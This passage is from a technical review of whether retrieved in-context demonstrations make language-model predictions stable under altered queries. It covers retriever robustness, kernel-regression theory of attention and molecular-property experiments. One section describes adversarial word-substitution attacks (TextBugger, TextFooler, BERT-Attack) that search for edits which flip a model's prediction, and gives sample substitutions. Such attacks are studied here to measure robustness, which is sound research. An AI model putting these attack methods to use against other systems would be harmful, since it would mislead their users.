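GAMIC also has a diversity rule, meant to stop the k examples from being near-copies of one another. It chooses examples one at a time, favouring those close to the query and far from the ones already chosen. A constant λ sets how much the second consideration counts. (The formula in the preprint, *Graph-based Molecular In-context Learning Grounded on Morgan Fingerprints* (2025), adds the distance between examples to a quantity that the rule minimises, which would favour near-copies if λ is positive. The accompanying text describes the opposite.)

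In one test, the language model Mistral-7B wrote descriptions of 3,300 molecules from a data set called ChEBI-20, using demonstrations from a pool of 26,407. METEOR, a measure from 0 to 1 of agreement with a reference text, came out as follows in the preprint:

| How the demonstrations were chosen | METEOR |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.287 |
| Fingerprints with Tanimoto similarity | 0.396 |
| Graph network trained only to reconstruct the molecule's bonds | 0.536 |
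| GAMIC | 0.585 |

The simpler graph network, trained without written descriptions, achieved about three-quarters of GAMIC's gain over fingerprints. GAMIC also trained on ChEBI-20's own training set. On descriptions from PubChem, a different source, GAMIC led the simpler network by only 0.421 to 0.403.

All these scores are for unaltered molecules. The diversity rule could make the choice of examples less stable, because each pick depends on the earlier ones, so an edit that changes the first may change the others too.

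### Counting what changed

Two measures describe how far a perturbation changes the retrieved examples. Top-k overlap is the share of the k examples that appear both before and after:

$$\text{overlap@}k = \frac{|R_k \cap \tilde{R}_k|}{k}$$

where R_k is the set retrieved before the change and R̃_k the set retrieved after it. Rank shift is the number of places an example moves in the ranking of the whole pool, usually averaged over all examples without regard to direction. In the battery example, one of the two retrieved reviews stays, so the top-2 overlap is 0.5. Two of the four reviews move by one place and two don't move, so the average rank shift is also 0.5.

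Some papers instead use Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in either set. *SPARC-RAG* (2026) uses it to compare what different wordings of a question retrieve. The two measures shouldn't be compared directly, since the battery example has an overlap of 1/2 on the first measure but a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. An overlap of o on the first measure corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of o/(2 − o).

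### Retrievers under typos, synonyms and paraphrases

Most studies of altered queries measure how relevant the results are, not how much they overlap with the original query's results. They usually report nDCG@10, which is higher when the top ten results include more relevant documents and when those documents rank nearer the top. This score can stay the same even when every document changes, if the new ones are equally relevant. These studies also test the retrieval of documents that answer a question, not solved examples, so they are indirect evidence about demonstrations.

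Li and colleagues altered queries automatically and calculated the share of nDCG@10 that each retriever lost. On MS MARCO, a set of short web queries, a typo in a single keyword had very different effects:

| Type of retriever | Models | Loss from one misspelt keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller text encoder | Contriever | about 42% |
| Smaller text encoder | BGE-M3 | about 17% |
| Large language model, trained for reasoning queries | DIVER, ReasonEmbed | about 27% |
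| Large language model, general purpose | Qwen3, Linq, GTE | 6–12% |

Replacing a word with a synonym caused losses of 22–27% across all the models, and paraphrasing caused losses of 13–20%. Larger models handled typos better, at least within the Qwen3 family. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, the loss from typos fell from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 10.1% for the largest.

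Some of the loss from synonyms probably comes from bad synonyms. In one example, "when did the apple iphone se come out" becomes "when did the apple iphone se arriving out", which a person might also struggle with.

Some retrievers generate document identifiers instead of comparing vectors. *Lost in Decoding?* (2026) tested one of these on 43 web queries. Misspellings lowered its nDCG@10 from 0.669 to 0.452 (32%), synonyms to 0.526 (21%) and paraphrases to 0.596 (11%). Reordering the words lowered it by only 2%.

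Rewording seems to affect retrieval less when queries are longer. MS MARCO queries average six words, whereas those in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, average nearly 18, and paraphrasing them lowered performance by only about 3%. Abdallah and colleagues replaced one to three words with synonyms in much longer queries, which averaged from about 90 to over 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the task. BGE, a small encoder, kept 98–99% of its nDCG@10, but this is less impressive given that its original score was only 13.7 out of 100. GTE-Qwen2, a general-purpose model, improved from 23.3 to 24.5. ReasonIR, which was trained for reasoning queries, fell from 24.1 to 18.7, so long queries don't protect every retriever.

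*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether the same items come back. Its retriever searches for components of a language model that match a written description. The researchers paraphrased the description and correlated the rankings from the two versions. The correlation was 0.50 with a small Sentence-BERT model and 0.85 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The setting is unusual, but the result fits the evidence that the choice of embedding model matters a great deal.

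### Overlap when the pool is altered

Qiu and colleagues reported top-k overlap for demonstrations, but they altered the pool of examples and left the test queries unchanged. They found that demonstrations with edited inputs and correct answers can lower accuracy, especially in smaller models, and they wanted to show that their edits were modest. For each query, they ranked the original examples and then ranked their edited versions. The top-8 overlap is the share of the top eight examples that appear in both rankings, counting an example and its edited version as the same.

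| Examples | BM25 | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.930 | 0.875 |
| Logic problems (ProverQA), easy | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Logic problems, medium | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| Logic problems, hard | 0.850 | 0.736 |
| Arithmetic problems (PROBLEMATHIC), simple | 0.816 | 0.799 |
| Arithmetic problems, complex | 0.840 | 0.845 |

TF-IDF, another word-overlap method, compares vectors of word counts weighted by how rare each word is. An overlap of 0.93 means that about 7.4 of the eight examples stayed the same on average, and 0.736 means about 5.9 did.

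The average rank shift makes the change look larger than top-k overlap does. With BM25, examples for the simple arithmetic problems moved 76 places on average, even though more than six of the top eight stayed in the top eight. Most of the movement must have been farther down the ranking, among examples that would never enter the prompt. Top-k overlap is therefore the more useful measure for the stability of predictions.

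These figures don't measure the effect of a misspelt query. Editing the pool changes each example differently, while a typo in the query affects its comparison with every example. If the misspelt word was the only informative one, as in the battery example, the overlap could be much lower. Qiu and colleagues also ranked examples only by shared words, so the figures don't cover embeddings.

### Retrieving once or retrieving again

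Researchers can test an altered query in two ways. They can retrieve demonstrations with the clean query and put the altered query in the prompt, or they can use the altered query for both steps. Only the second method matches real use, where the system never receives the clean query.

Let D(x) be the demonstrations retrieved for the clean query x, x̃ the altered query, and A the accuracy with a given query and set of demonstrations. The full loss of accuracy is the sum of two parts:

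$$\underbrace{A(x, D(x)) - A(\tilde{x}, D(x))}_{\text{from the altered query}} \;+\; \underbrace{A(\tilde{x}, D(x)) - A(\tilde{x}, D(\tilde{x}))}_{\text{from the changed demonstrations}}$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% on clean queries, 74% on altered queries with the old demonstrations and 70% on altered queries with newly retrieved ones. A test that retrieves only once measures a loss of six points, but users would experience a loss of ten. The other four points come from the change in demonstrations, which can't happen when the demonstrations are fixed, so the test misses a disadvantage specific to retrieval. Readers of attack studies like that of Yu and colleagues therefore need to know which procedure the researchers used.

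The effect of retrieving again may be large in live systems. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) covers chat systems that search the web and then recommend brands. When a request was reworded without changing its meaning, the Jaccard overlap between the recommended brands was only 0.288. Repeating the same request also changed the recommendations, but the overlap was 21 to 32 percentage points lower for reworded requests than for repeated ones. The paper attributes this gap to changes in the retrieved pages, although the new wording could also have affected the model's output directly.

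The second part of the loss can also be negative, which means the new demonstrations help. This is most likely when the edit changes the correct answer, since the old demonstrations were chosen for a different question. If someone edits ethanol into ethylamine and asks how basic it is, a demonstration about an amine is much more informative than one about an alcohol.

Before searching, a system can try to undo changes to the input that should not affect the answer. A spelling corrector would correct a misspelling of "battery", and converting every SMILES string to one canonical form makes CCO and OCC identical. Neither method applies when an atom has been edited, because the user is asking about the edited molecule.

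## How the model turns retrieved examples into a prediction

The model receives the retrieved examples as plain text, without the retriever's similarity scores, and it need not give the closest example the most weight. It might average the examples' answers, giving more weight to those most similar to the query. It might also copy the closest example's answer, or combine the examples with what it learned in training. Changing the query affects the prediction differently in each case.

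### A weighted average inside attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, move information between parts of a text through an operation called attention. At the end of the prompt, attention computes a vector q. For each example i it also computes a key uᵢ, which determines how well the example matches q, and a value vᵢ, which carries information from the example. The output is

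$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot u_i/\sqrt{d})\; v_i}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot u_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the number of entries in each vector. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials, a step called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one.

Two simplifications turn this into a rule for predicting. Let each value contain only the example's answer yᵢ, and write the match q·uᵢ/√d as sᵢ/τ, where sᵢ is the similarity between the query and example i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Then

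$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Statisticians call this kernel regression, where the kernel is the function that turns a similarity into a weight. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) traces the formula to two 1964 papers, one by Nadaraya and one by Watson, and notes that the exponential is one of many possible kernels. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the bound from the smoothness condition applies to this average too.

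The temperature τ sets how many examples meaningfully affect the prediction. When τ is very high, all the examples get nearly equal weight. When τ is close to zero, the most similar example gets almost all the weight, so copying its answer is the extreme case of averaging. A real model has dozens of layers, each with many attention units (heads). Its values contain much more information than the examples' answers, and some of the weight goes to the instructions and the query's own words.

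### What an edit does to the average

Take three invented examples and τ = 0.1. An edit to the query changes its similarities to them from (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.8, 0.5):

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity before | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weight before | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| Similarity after | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Weight after | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |

Neighbours keep the prediction stable only when their answers agree. If the answers are (2.0, 2.2, 5.0), the prediction moves from about 2.07 to 2.25. If they are (5.0, 2.2, 2.0), it moves from about 4.24 to 2.92, seven times as far. The edit, the weights and the range of the answers are the same in both cases. But most of the weight that moves goes from example 1 to example 2, and their answers differ by 0.2 in the first case and by 2.8 in the second.

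The effect of a small change in one similarity is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{w_i\,(y_i - \hat{y})}{\tau}$$

An example therefore moves the prediction most when its weight is large and its answer is far from the current prediction. An example with a small weight can still matter if its answer is far enough away. If the answers are 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0, example 3 gains only three percentage points of weight but accounts for about half of the shift.

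A low temperature makes the prediction more sensitive, because τ is in the denominator. Here is the same edit at three temperatures:

| | Answers 2.0, 2.2, 5.0 | Answers 5.0, 2.2, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| τ near 0 (copy the closest) | 2.00 → 2.20 | 5.00 → 2.20 |
| τ = 0.1 | 2.07 → 2.25 | 4.24 → 2.92 |
| τ = 1 | 2.80 → 2.92 | 3.27 → 3.10 |

At τ = 1 the prediction barely changes, but it also barely depends on the query. In the first column, the two closest examples have answers near 2, and the distant third example raises the prediction before the edit to 2.80. Averaging widely can make predictions more stable but less accurate.

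The move from 4.24 to 2.92 is entirely error if the edit was a typo and the first prediction was right, but it may be an improvement if the edit swapped an atom and really made the molecule more like example 2. The formula uses only similarities and answers, so it treats both edits the same way. The example also assumes that the retrieved demonstrations don't change.

### What the proofs cover

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, compared a kernel average with the ideal prediction, the one that follows from applying the rules of probability to the prompt. They proved that with n demonstrations the gap between the two is, with high probability, about

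$$\eta^2 \epsilon_\theta + o\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\ln\tfrac{4m}{\delta}}\right)$$

where m is the size of the vocabulary and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The second term vanishes as n grows. The first doesn't, because ε_θ measures how much the task differs from the training text (η limits the size of certain matrices in the proof).

The proof treats the training text as the output of hidden Markov models, simple random processes that step through unseen states and emit a word at each step. It also assumes that the separators between examples are unmistakable and that different tasks produce clearly different text. Han and colleagues use the result to explain why retrieval helps, since choosing similar examples resembles narrowing a kernel's window. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem assumes that the demonstrations are drawn independently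 at random from the task rather than chosen for similarity. It also doesn't show that any trained network reaches the ideal prediction.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, asked what temperature an attention unit would learn. They studied a single head whose values contain only the answers. Each training prompt holds n inputs with noisy answers from a new function, and all the functions have slopes of at most L. For inputs of length one, the weights depend on distance as in the formula above. For functions made of two straight pieces, the best inverse temperature satisfies, up to constant factors,

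$$\Lambda^{\beta} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau} \;\le\; \Lambda^{2\beta}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}, \quad \beta = \frac{1}{d+2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and d is the number of input dimensions. The window should be narrower for steeper functions and more examples, and wider for noisier answers. The dependence is weak. With five dimensions, doubling L multiplies the lower limit by about 1.2 and the upper limit by about 1.5.

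Training fixes this window, so the model can predict poorly on tasks with a different slope. Collins and colleagues proved that the error stays above a certain level if a new task is steeper or flatter than the training tasks. In simulations, attention trained on straight-line functions with slope 1 did well on cosine functions with slope 1, while attention trained on other cosine functions, with slopes of 0.1 or 10, did badly. A model with a window suited to steep tasks would therefore overreact to small edits on a flat task, at least in this simplified setting.

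They also proved a result that is more encouraging for stability. Suppose the answers depend on only a few directions in the input space. For linear functions with either noise-free answers or only two examples, the best attention weights (within a restricted family) ignore all the other directions. An edit that moves the query only along those ignored directions changes none of the similarities, so the prediction stays the same. If a model learned to ignore spelling in this way, a typo would not affect its prediction. But the proof covers only one layer and inputs that are already vectors. A full language model builds its representation of the text over many layers, and a misspelling can also move the query along the relevant directions.

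### Evidence from a working language model

Han and colleagues also looked for the average inside GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 attention heads each. For every head, they averaged the examples' labels, weighted by the head's attention to each example, and compared the result with GPT-J's output. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the best head matched the output in 89.2% of cases. On five other tasks, the best head for each task matched it in 62.8% to 83.6% of cases.

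These numbers somewhat overstate the evidence for the account. With 448 heads to choose from, some will agree with the output by luck, and on a task with two labels a random guess agrees half the time. On MNLI, a weighted vote from the best head had an accuracy of 97.4%, while GPT-J itself had 38.3%. This result is hard to believe and casts some doubt on the evaluation for that task.

When the researchers weighted the labels by the similarity of sentence embeddings from two standard encoders, accuracy on SST-2 was 50% and 52%, no better than guessing. Weighting them by the attention of the best head gave 79%. So even if GPT-J averages the labels, it does not weight them by the similarity that a retriever would use. The heads that best reproduced the output tended to attend to examples for which GPT-J, given the text alone, predicted next words similar to those it predicted for the query,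 though the correlation was not high. When a query is altered, a small change in the retriever's score therefore doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights GPT-J gives the examples.

A plain average also can't explain two things that models do. Their predictions change with the order of the examples, which makes no difference to an average. They also sometimes predict well when the examples have random labels, which should make any average of those labels inaccurate. Han and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest that models also draw on other knowledge.

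### Copying the closest answer

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that a single softmax attention layer can learn to behave like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the example most similar to the input. They trained the layer on prompts with labelled examples and one unlabelled input, using gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. Gradient descent can get stuck on this kind of problem, but the layer still learned to copy. Because the result is for a very small network, it leaves open how often large language models copy labels in this way.

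Voting among several neighbours appears to be harder for such a network. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that one layer with finite weights can't answer every case in the class studied correctly in a single pass. Softmax weights change smoothly with similarity, while an exact vote gives the k nearest examples equal weight and the rest none. The layer can learn the task if it produces intermediate steps before the answer (chain-of-thought).

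A model that copies the closest example's answer keeps the same prediction as long as that example stays closest. In the worked example, the two highest similarities were 0.9 and 0.8. If an edit changes every similarity by less than 0.05, half the gap between them, example 1 must stay closest. The actual edit lowered example 1's similarity by 0.2, so the model copied example 2's answer instead. Copying is therefore stable when one example is clearly the closest and unstable when two examples with different answers are nearly tied.

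### Examples combined with prior knowledge

A model may also know something about the query before it sees any example. The simplest way to write this is

$$\hat{y} = \lambda\, g(x) + (1-\lambda)\sum_i w_i\, y_i$$

where g(x) is the prediction from training alone and λ is how much the model relies on it. If g(x) doesn't react to an edit, an equal mix (λ = 0.5) halves the shift from 4.24 to 2.92 in the worked example. But g(x) can be wrong, and it may have instabilities of its own.

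Busch and colleagues tried to separate the two sources in their study of molecular properties. They tested nine models, three sizes each of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, with 0, 60 and 1,000 examples. They chose the examples at random rather than by similarity to the query, so the model had to find the similar ones itself. The prompts told it to identify similar molecules, rank them by similarity, exclude those with low similarity and report a weighted average of the remaining molecules' values, a procedure close to kernel regression.

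With no examples, the largest models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 with measured solubilities. For lipophilicity the figure was roughly 0.3 to 0.4 across models, and for the QM7 energies it was near zero for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding examples didn't always help:

| Comparison | Cases in which it held | Average change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 examples worse than none | 19 of 27 | −0.04 |
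| 1,000 examples better than 60 | 21 of 27 | +0.11 |
| 1,000 examples better than none | 17 of 27 | +0.08 |
| The same, largest models only | 8 of 9 | +0.18 |

Busch and colleagues interpret the dip at 60 examples as a conflict in which the examples disturb the model's prior knowledge but are too few to replace it. The dip is statistically significant in their sign test (p = 0.026), but that test treats the 27 cases as independent, even though related models were tested on the same molecules.

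Some of the dip may also come from the prompt's instructions instead of the examples. With no examples, the prompt named the data set and instructed the model to give only a number. With 60 examples, it instructed the model to report a weighted average, so a model that had already learned a better value would have to give that value up to comply. The researchers make the same point about a control experiment and used simpler prompts there for that reason.

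They then kept the 1,000 examples and withheld information in six stages. They replaced the property's name with a vaguer one, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 100 in reverse order, and swapped every character in the SMILES strings for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had these correlations:

| What the prompt contained | Solubility | Lipophilicity | QM7 energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property named, original values | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
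| Property hinted at, values rescaled | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| "Molecular property", original values | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| "Molecular property", values rescaled | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| "Sample property", disguised SMILES, original values | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| "Sample property", disguised SMILES, values rescaled | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The examples alone were almost enough to predict solubility, but much of the performance on lipophilicity came from prior knowledge. Without that knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted lipophilicity no better than the plain nearest-neighbour predictor, whose best correlation was 0.49.

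A simple average of neighbours doesn't explain the solubility results, because the nearest-neighbour predictor reached only 0.81. Prior knowledge doesn't explain them either. In the sine-wave control, the transformed values had a correlation of only −0.19 with the real solubilities, so knowing the real values was nearly useless. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still achieved between 0.63 and 0.75, compared with 0.49 for nearest neighbours. Busch and colleagues suggest that the models use a measure of similarity better suited to the problem than Tanimoto, and compare the disguised task to fitting a regression on features of the strings. On that task, none of the models clearly beat a linear model on character counts.

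The clearest sign of harmful prior knowledge comes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, whose correlation on QM7 rose from about 0.06 with full information to about 0.44 with everything disguised. The true energies lie between about −2,500 and −500, but without examples the models often guessed values around 100 or got the sign wrong. Disguising the task may have suppressed this false expectation. It may also have helped because numbers from 0 to 100 are easier to handle. Hiding the property's name and rescaling the values gave nearly all the improvement even with the SMILES left intact, which is consistent with this second explanation.

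A control with 45 boiling points from Wikipedia, which the models had evidently memorised, revealed another use for examples. Each prompt contained 30 of the compounds with their values:

| What the prompt contained | Predictions matching to three digits |
|---|---|
| Property named, original values | 61.1% |
| Property not named, original values | 51.4% |
| Property hinted at, values rescaled | 10.2% |
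| Property not named, values rescaled | 2.1% |
| Disguised strings, original values | 0.4% |

In the second row, the models inferred the intended property from the examples and then recalled its value. Some could also recall a boiling point and convert it to the rescaled units. In the third row's setting, when Gemini 2.5 Flash got the first digit right, it also got the second right 79% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

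Examples used in this way show the model what to report and on what scale. They needn't resemble the query, so replacing a close neighbour with a distant one might do little harm. But the model has to recognise the molecule in the query, and the last row shows how completely recall fails when it can't. Busch and colleagues swapped every character, which is much more drastic than a typo or an alternative spelling of a SMILES string, and they made the change consistently throughout the prompt, not just in the query. Their results therefore identify where predictions come from but don't measure how stable they are under an edit.

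### Theories about changing the examples

Two theoretical papers from 2026 address reliability more directly, but both are about the choice of examples. In *Stability of In-Context Learning*, Wang and Xia (2026) keep the query fixed and draw two independent random sets of K demonstrations. They call a model stable at length K if the two prompts nearly always produce similar output probabilities.

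Measuring this takes many runs of the model, so Wang and Xia use a substitute called spectral coverage. They turn each demonstration into a vector φ(xᵢ) and compute

$$\hat{\Sigma}_{K,\rho} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^{\top} + \rho I$$

where ρ is a small constant that prevents numerical trouble. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix indicates how well the examples cover the direction that they cover least. They proved a lower limit on K that keeps this eigenvalue above a chosen threshold with high probability, provided the vectors have no heavy tails. The link to predictions is looser. It assumes that the model acts like a ridge regression fitted to the demonstrations, whose coefficients vary less between sets when the smallest eigenvalue is large.

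In tests on six commercial models, the recommended K was about 1.3 to 1.9 times the number at which accuracy levelled off on classification tasks, and up to 2.5 times on HotpotQA. A correction fitted on validation data reduced the ratio to between 1.02 and 1.20. Wang and Xia point out that accuracy can level off while individual predictions still vary, and they report direct measurements of stability on a smaller set of cases as support.

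Nearest-neighbour retrieval reduces coverage because close neighbours of one query tend to resemble one another. Two example vectors of length one give a smallest eigenvalue of 0.5 (with ρ = 0) if they are at right angles, but only 0.05 if their cosine is 0.9. Close neighbours would therefore score badly on this measure even when they all support the correct answer. The proof assumes randomly drawn examples, so it doesn't apply to retrieved neighbours.

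Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, do study retrieved examples. They compare n random demonstrations from the same source as the queries with the n nearest ones from a pool of m examples that may come from elsewhere. They model the prediction as a vote. Most of the random examples are too far from the query to be useful, so only the closest of them vote, while all n retrieved examples do. If the pool is large enough, the error in excess of the best possible classifier is at most

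$$\text{random: } C\, n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2}\cdot\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{retrieved: } \varepsilon + C'\, n^{-\frac{\beta+1}{2}}$$

The constant α is larger for smoother tasks, and β is larger when fewer queries have nearly even odds between the two labels. With α = 1 and β = 0, quadrupling n divides the bound for random examples by about 1.6 and the second term of the bound for retrieved examples by 2. The bound for retrieved examples also includes ε, the share of queries for which the pool's labels may be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from the pool can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 across all such cases.

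In simulations with 16 examples, retrieval remained the better choice until the pool's labels were reversed for about 40% of queries. TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from examples in tables, closely tracked the nearest-neighbour vote when the pool and the queries came from the same source. This gives the neighbour accounts some support outside language.

A language test used sentences that several people had rated for sentiment, with about 40% disagreement. The language model Qwen3.5-4B had to predict one person's ratings. Retrieving examples from that person's own ratings worked clearly better than drawing them at random. When the pool also contained ratings by 100 other people, retrieval was still better with up to 16 examples. It got worse as the share of other people's ratings grew, until random examples from the right person were better. Using a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did not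 remove the problem.

The theory is about accuracy and does not compare predictions for the same query before and after a change. One could try to apply it to typos by treating misspelt queries as one source and a pool of clean text as another. A typo does not change the correct answer, so it adds nothing to ε. But the bound also requires every kind of input among the queries to occur in the pool at a comparable rate. Clean text contains few misspellings, so the guarantee would probably not cover misspelt queries unless the pool also contained misspelt examples.

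## Tests on altered text

Yu and colleagues seem to have run the first systematic comparison to test whether retrieved examples steady a model's predictions. They used six classification datasets. In SST-2 and MR, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and in CR it does the same for product reviews. In RTE and MNLI, the model decides whether one text follows from another. In TREC, it sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number.

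In the main tests, Yu and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-7B eight demonstrations. They averaged the results of three random draws and compared that average with the results from three retrievers: BM25, SBERT (a small sentence-embedding model) and Instructor (an embedding model that also takes a written instruction). They also attacked the demonstrations, and retrieval did worse in those tests, but the results below are for attacks on the query alone.

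### How the attacks work

Three programs altered the queries. Each one estimates which words matter most to the model's prediction, then replaces them until the prediction becomes wrong or no allowed change is left. The replacements come from different places:

| Attack | Replacements | Example from RTE |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | typos and words with similar vectors | "commercially used" → "commercially utilize" |
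| TextFooler | words with similar vectors and the same part of speech | "death sentence" → "death condemnation" |
| BERT-Attack | words that the BERT model finds plausible in context | "heap leaching" → "heap leachmanufacturing" |

Yu and colleagues call TextBugger typo-based, but the one example they print contains no typo, so its results aren't a clean test of misspelling.

Some of the edits may also damage the meaning. When students labelled 100 altered RTE examples, they got 82% to 87% right, depending on the attack. The comparison figure for unaltered examples is 88%, but it is reported as the model's accuracy, not the students'. Most altered examples were evidently still readable, but a few points of any drop in accuracy could come from edits that also confuse people.

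These attacks can push accuracy far below guessing because they search for changes that make the model wrong. Guessing would get half of the answers right on RTE, but with random demonstrations, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 1.6%.

### The average gain, dataset by dataset

Averaged over the six datasets and three attacks, the attack success rate was 59.0% with random demonstrations and 54.1% with Instructor, the best retriever, a reduction that Yu and colleagues report as 4.87 points. It was about 54.9% with either BM25 or SBERT.

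The attack success rate is relative to clean accuracy, so it helps to look at how many altered queries the model answered correctly. These are the averages over the three attacks, calculated from the detailed results:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| MR | 46.1 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 46.0 |
| CR | 42.9 | 48.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
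| RTE | 10.7 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| MNLI | 23.7 | 25.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| TREC | 30.6 | 37.5 | 47.9 | 39.3 |
| Average | 33.4 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Average on clean queries | 79.9 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 |

Retrieval raised average accuracy under attack by four to five points. But it also raised accuracy on unaltered queries by 1.5 to 3.3 points, so between a third and two thirds of the gain was present without any attack. The drop in accuracy caused by the attacks shrank by only 2 to 2.6 points, from about 46.5.

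The gain also varies by dataset. Retrieval made no difference on MR. SBERT was easily the best choice on TREC but slightly worse than random demonstrations on RTE, where BM25 did best. Retrieval had higher accuracy under attack than random demonstrations in 44 of the 54 comparisons (three retrievers, three attacks, six datasets) and a lower attack success rate in 38. Yu and colleagues' statement that all three retrievers beat random demonstrations on all three attacks is true of the averages but not of every dataset.

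Two results under TextFooler show how far apart the individual cases can be. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was 52.2% with random demonstrations and 63.8% with SBERT. On TREC, it was 32.3% with random demonstrations and 25.2% with Instructor. The second result looks more trustworthy than the first. Yu and colleagues repeated the tests with 2, 4 and 16 demonstrations, and on SST-2 the large gain appears only at eight:

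| TextFooler, accuracy (%) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, random | 49.8 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 49.4 |
| SST-2, SBERT | 51.6 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 53.3 |
| SST-2, Instructor | 53.6 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 53.2 |
| TREC, random | 27.5 | 26.3 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
| TREC, Instructor | 11.8 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 35.0 |

SBERT's figure for eight demonstrations may be a copying error, because it matches its TextBugger figure to two decimals. On TREC, Instructor did worse than random demonstrations at every number of demonstrations. None of the individual differences is very reliable. With eight demonstrations on TREC, the three random draws had a standard deviation of about seven points, nearly as large as the gap between Instructor and random demonstrations.

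### More demonstrations help retrieval more

The number of demonstrations matters more than the choice of retriever. Averaging over all datasets and attacks, and over the three retrievers, gives:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations | 32.5 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| Retrieved demonstrations | 31.9 | 33.2 | 38.3 | 40.5 |

Retrieval brought essentially no benefit with two or four demonstrations. (Two of BM25's accuracies on CR are exactly zero and look like missing results, but replacing them with plausible values would raise the retrieval averages for two and four demonstrations by only about 0.6 points.) With 16 demonstrations, retrieval's advantage was more than six points, while accuracy with random demonstrations had hardly improved. Possibly, a single misleading neighbour can decide a prediction when there are only two demonstrations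 but rarely does when there are 16, as long as most of the others have the right label.

All of these figures come from attacks in which the attacker can query the model repeatedly and keep whatever works. Ordinary mistakes should do less damage, and another experiment supports this. Yu and colleagues took RTE inputs that had fooled one model and gave them to others. Most types of attack succeeded 15% to 40% of the time on models of similar size, whereas query attacks aimed directly at LLaMA-2-7B averaged between 74% and 88%, depending on the retriever.

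### Old demonstrations or new ones

Yu and colleagues don't say whether they retrieved demonstrations again for each altered query. Their sample prompts for the three attacks show the same demonstrations before and after the query is altered. This suggests that they retrieved only once, using the clean query, although a small edit could also have left the nearest examples unchanged.

If demonstrations were retrieved only once, the test left out any harm from changed demonstrations, and retrieval's advantage of four to five points is probably overstated, though it is hard to tell by how much. TREC questions are about a fifth as long as RTE inputs, so retrieving again would probably matter more on TREC, where retrieval's advantage was largest.

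Repeated retrieval would also help an attacker, who could then look for a word that misleads the model, brings in bad demonstrations, or does both.

### Neighbours as a direct vote

kNN-ICL, a method that Yu and colleagues took from earlier work, uses neighbours without putting them in the prompt. For every stored example, it builds a prompt with one demonstration per label, runs the model, and saves the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. It does the same for the query and finds the m stored examples with the most similar probabilities. Their labels then count towards the final score of each label y:

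$$\text{score}(y) = (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid \text{prompt}) + \alpha\, \frac{m_y}{m}$$

Here m_y is the number of neighbours with label y. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2 and m to half the number of demonstrations, so the main tests use four neighbours.

With α at 0.2, the neighbours have little power to correct a mistake. Suppose there are two labels, the attacked model favours the wrong one, and all four neighbours have the right one. They can overrule the model only if

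$$0.8\,(1-p) + 0.2 > 0.8\,p$$

where p is the probability the model gives the wrong label, so p has to be below 62.5%. The neighbours are also not an independent second opinion. The method finds them through the model's own output for the altered query, so an edit that pushes that output towards the wrong label is likely to bring in neighbours with the wrong label as well.

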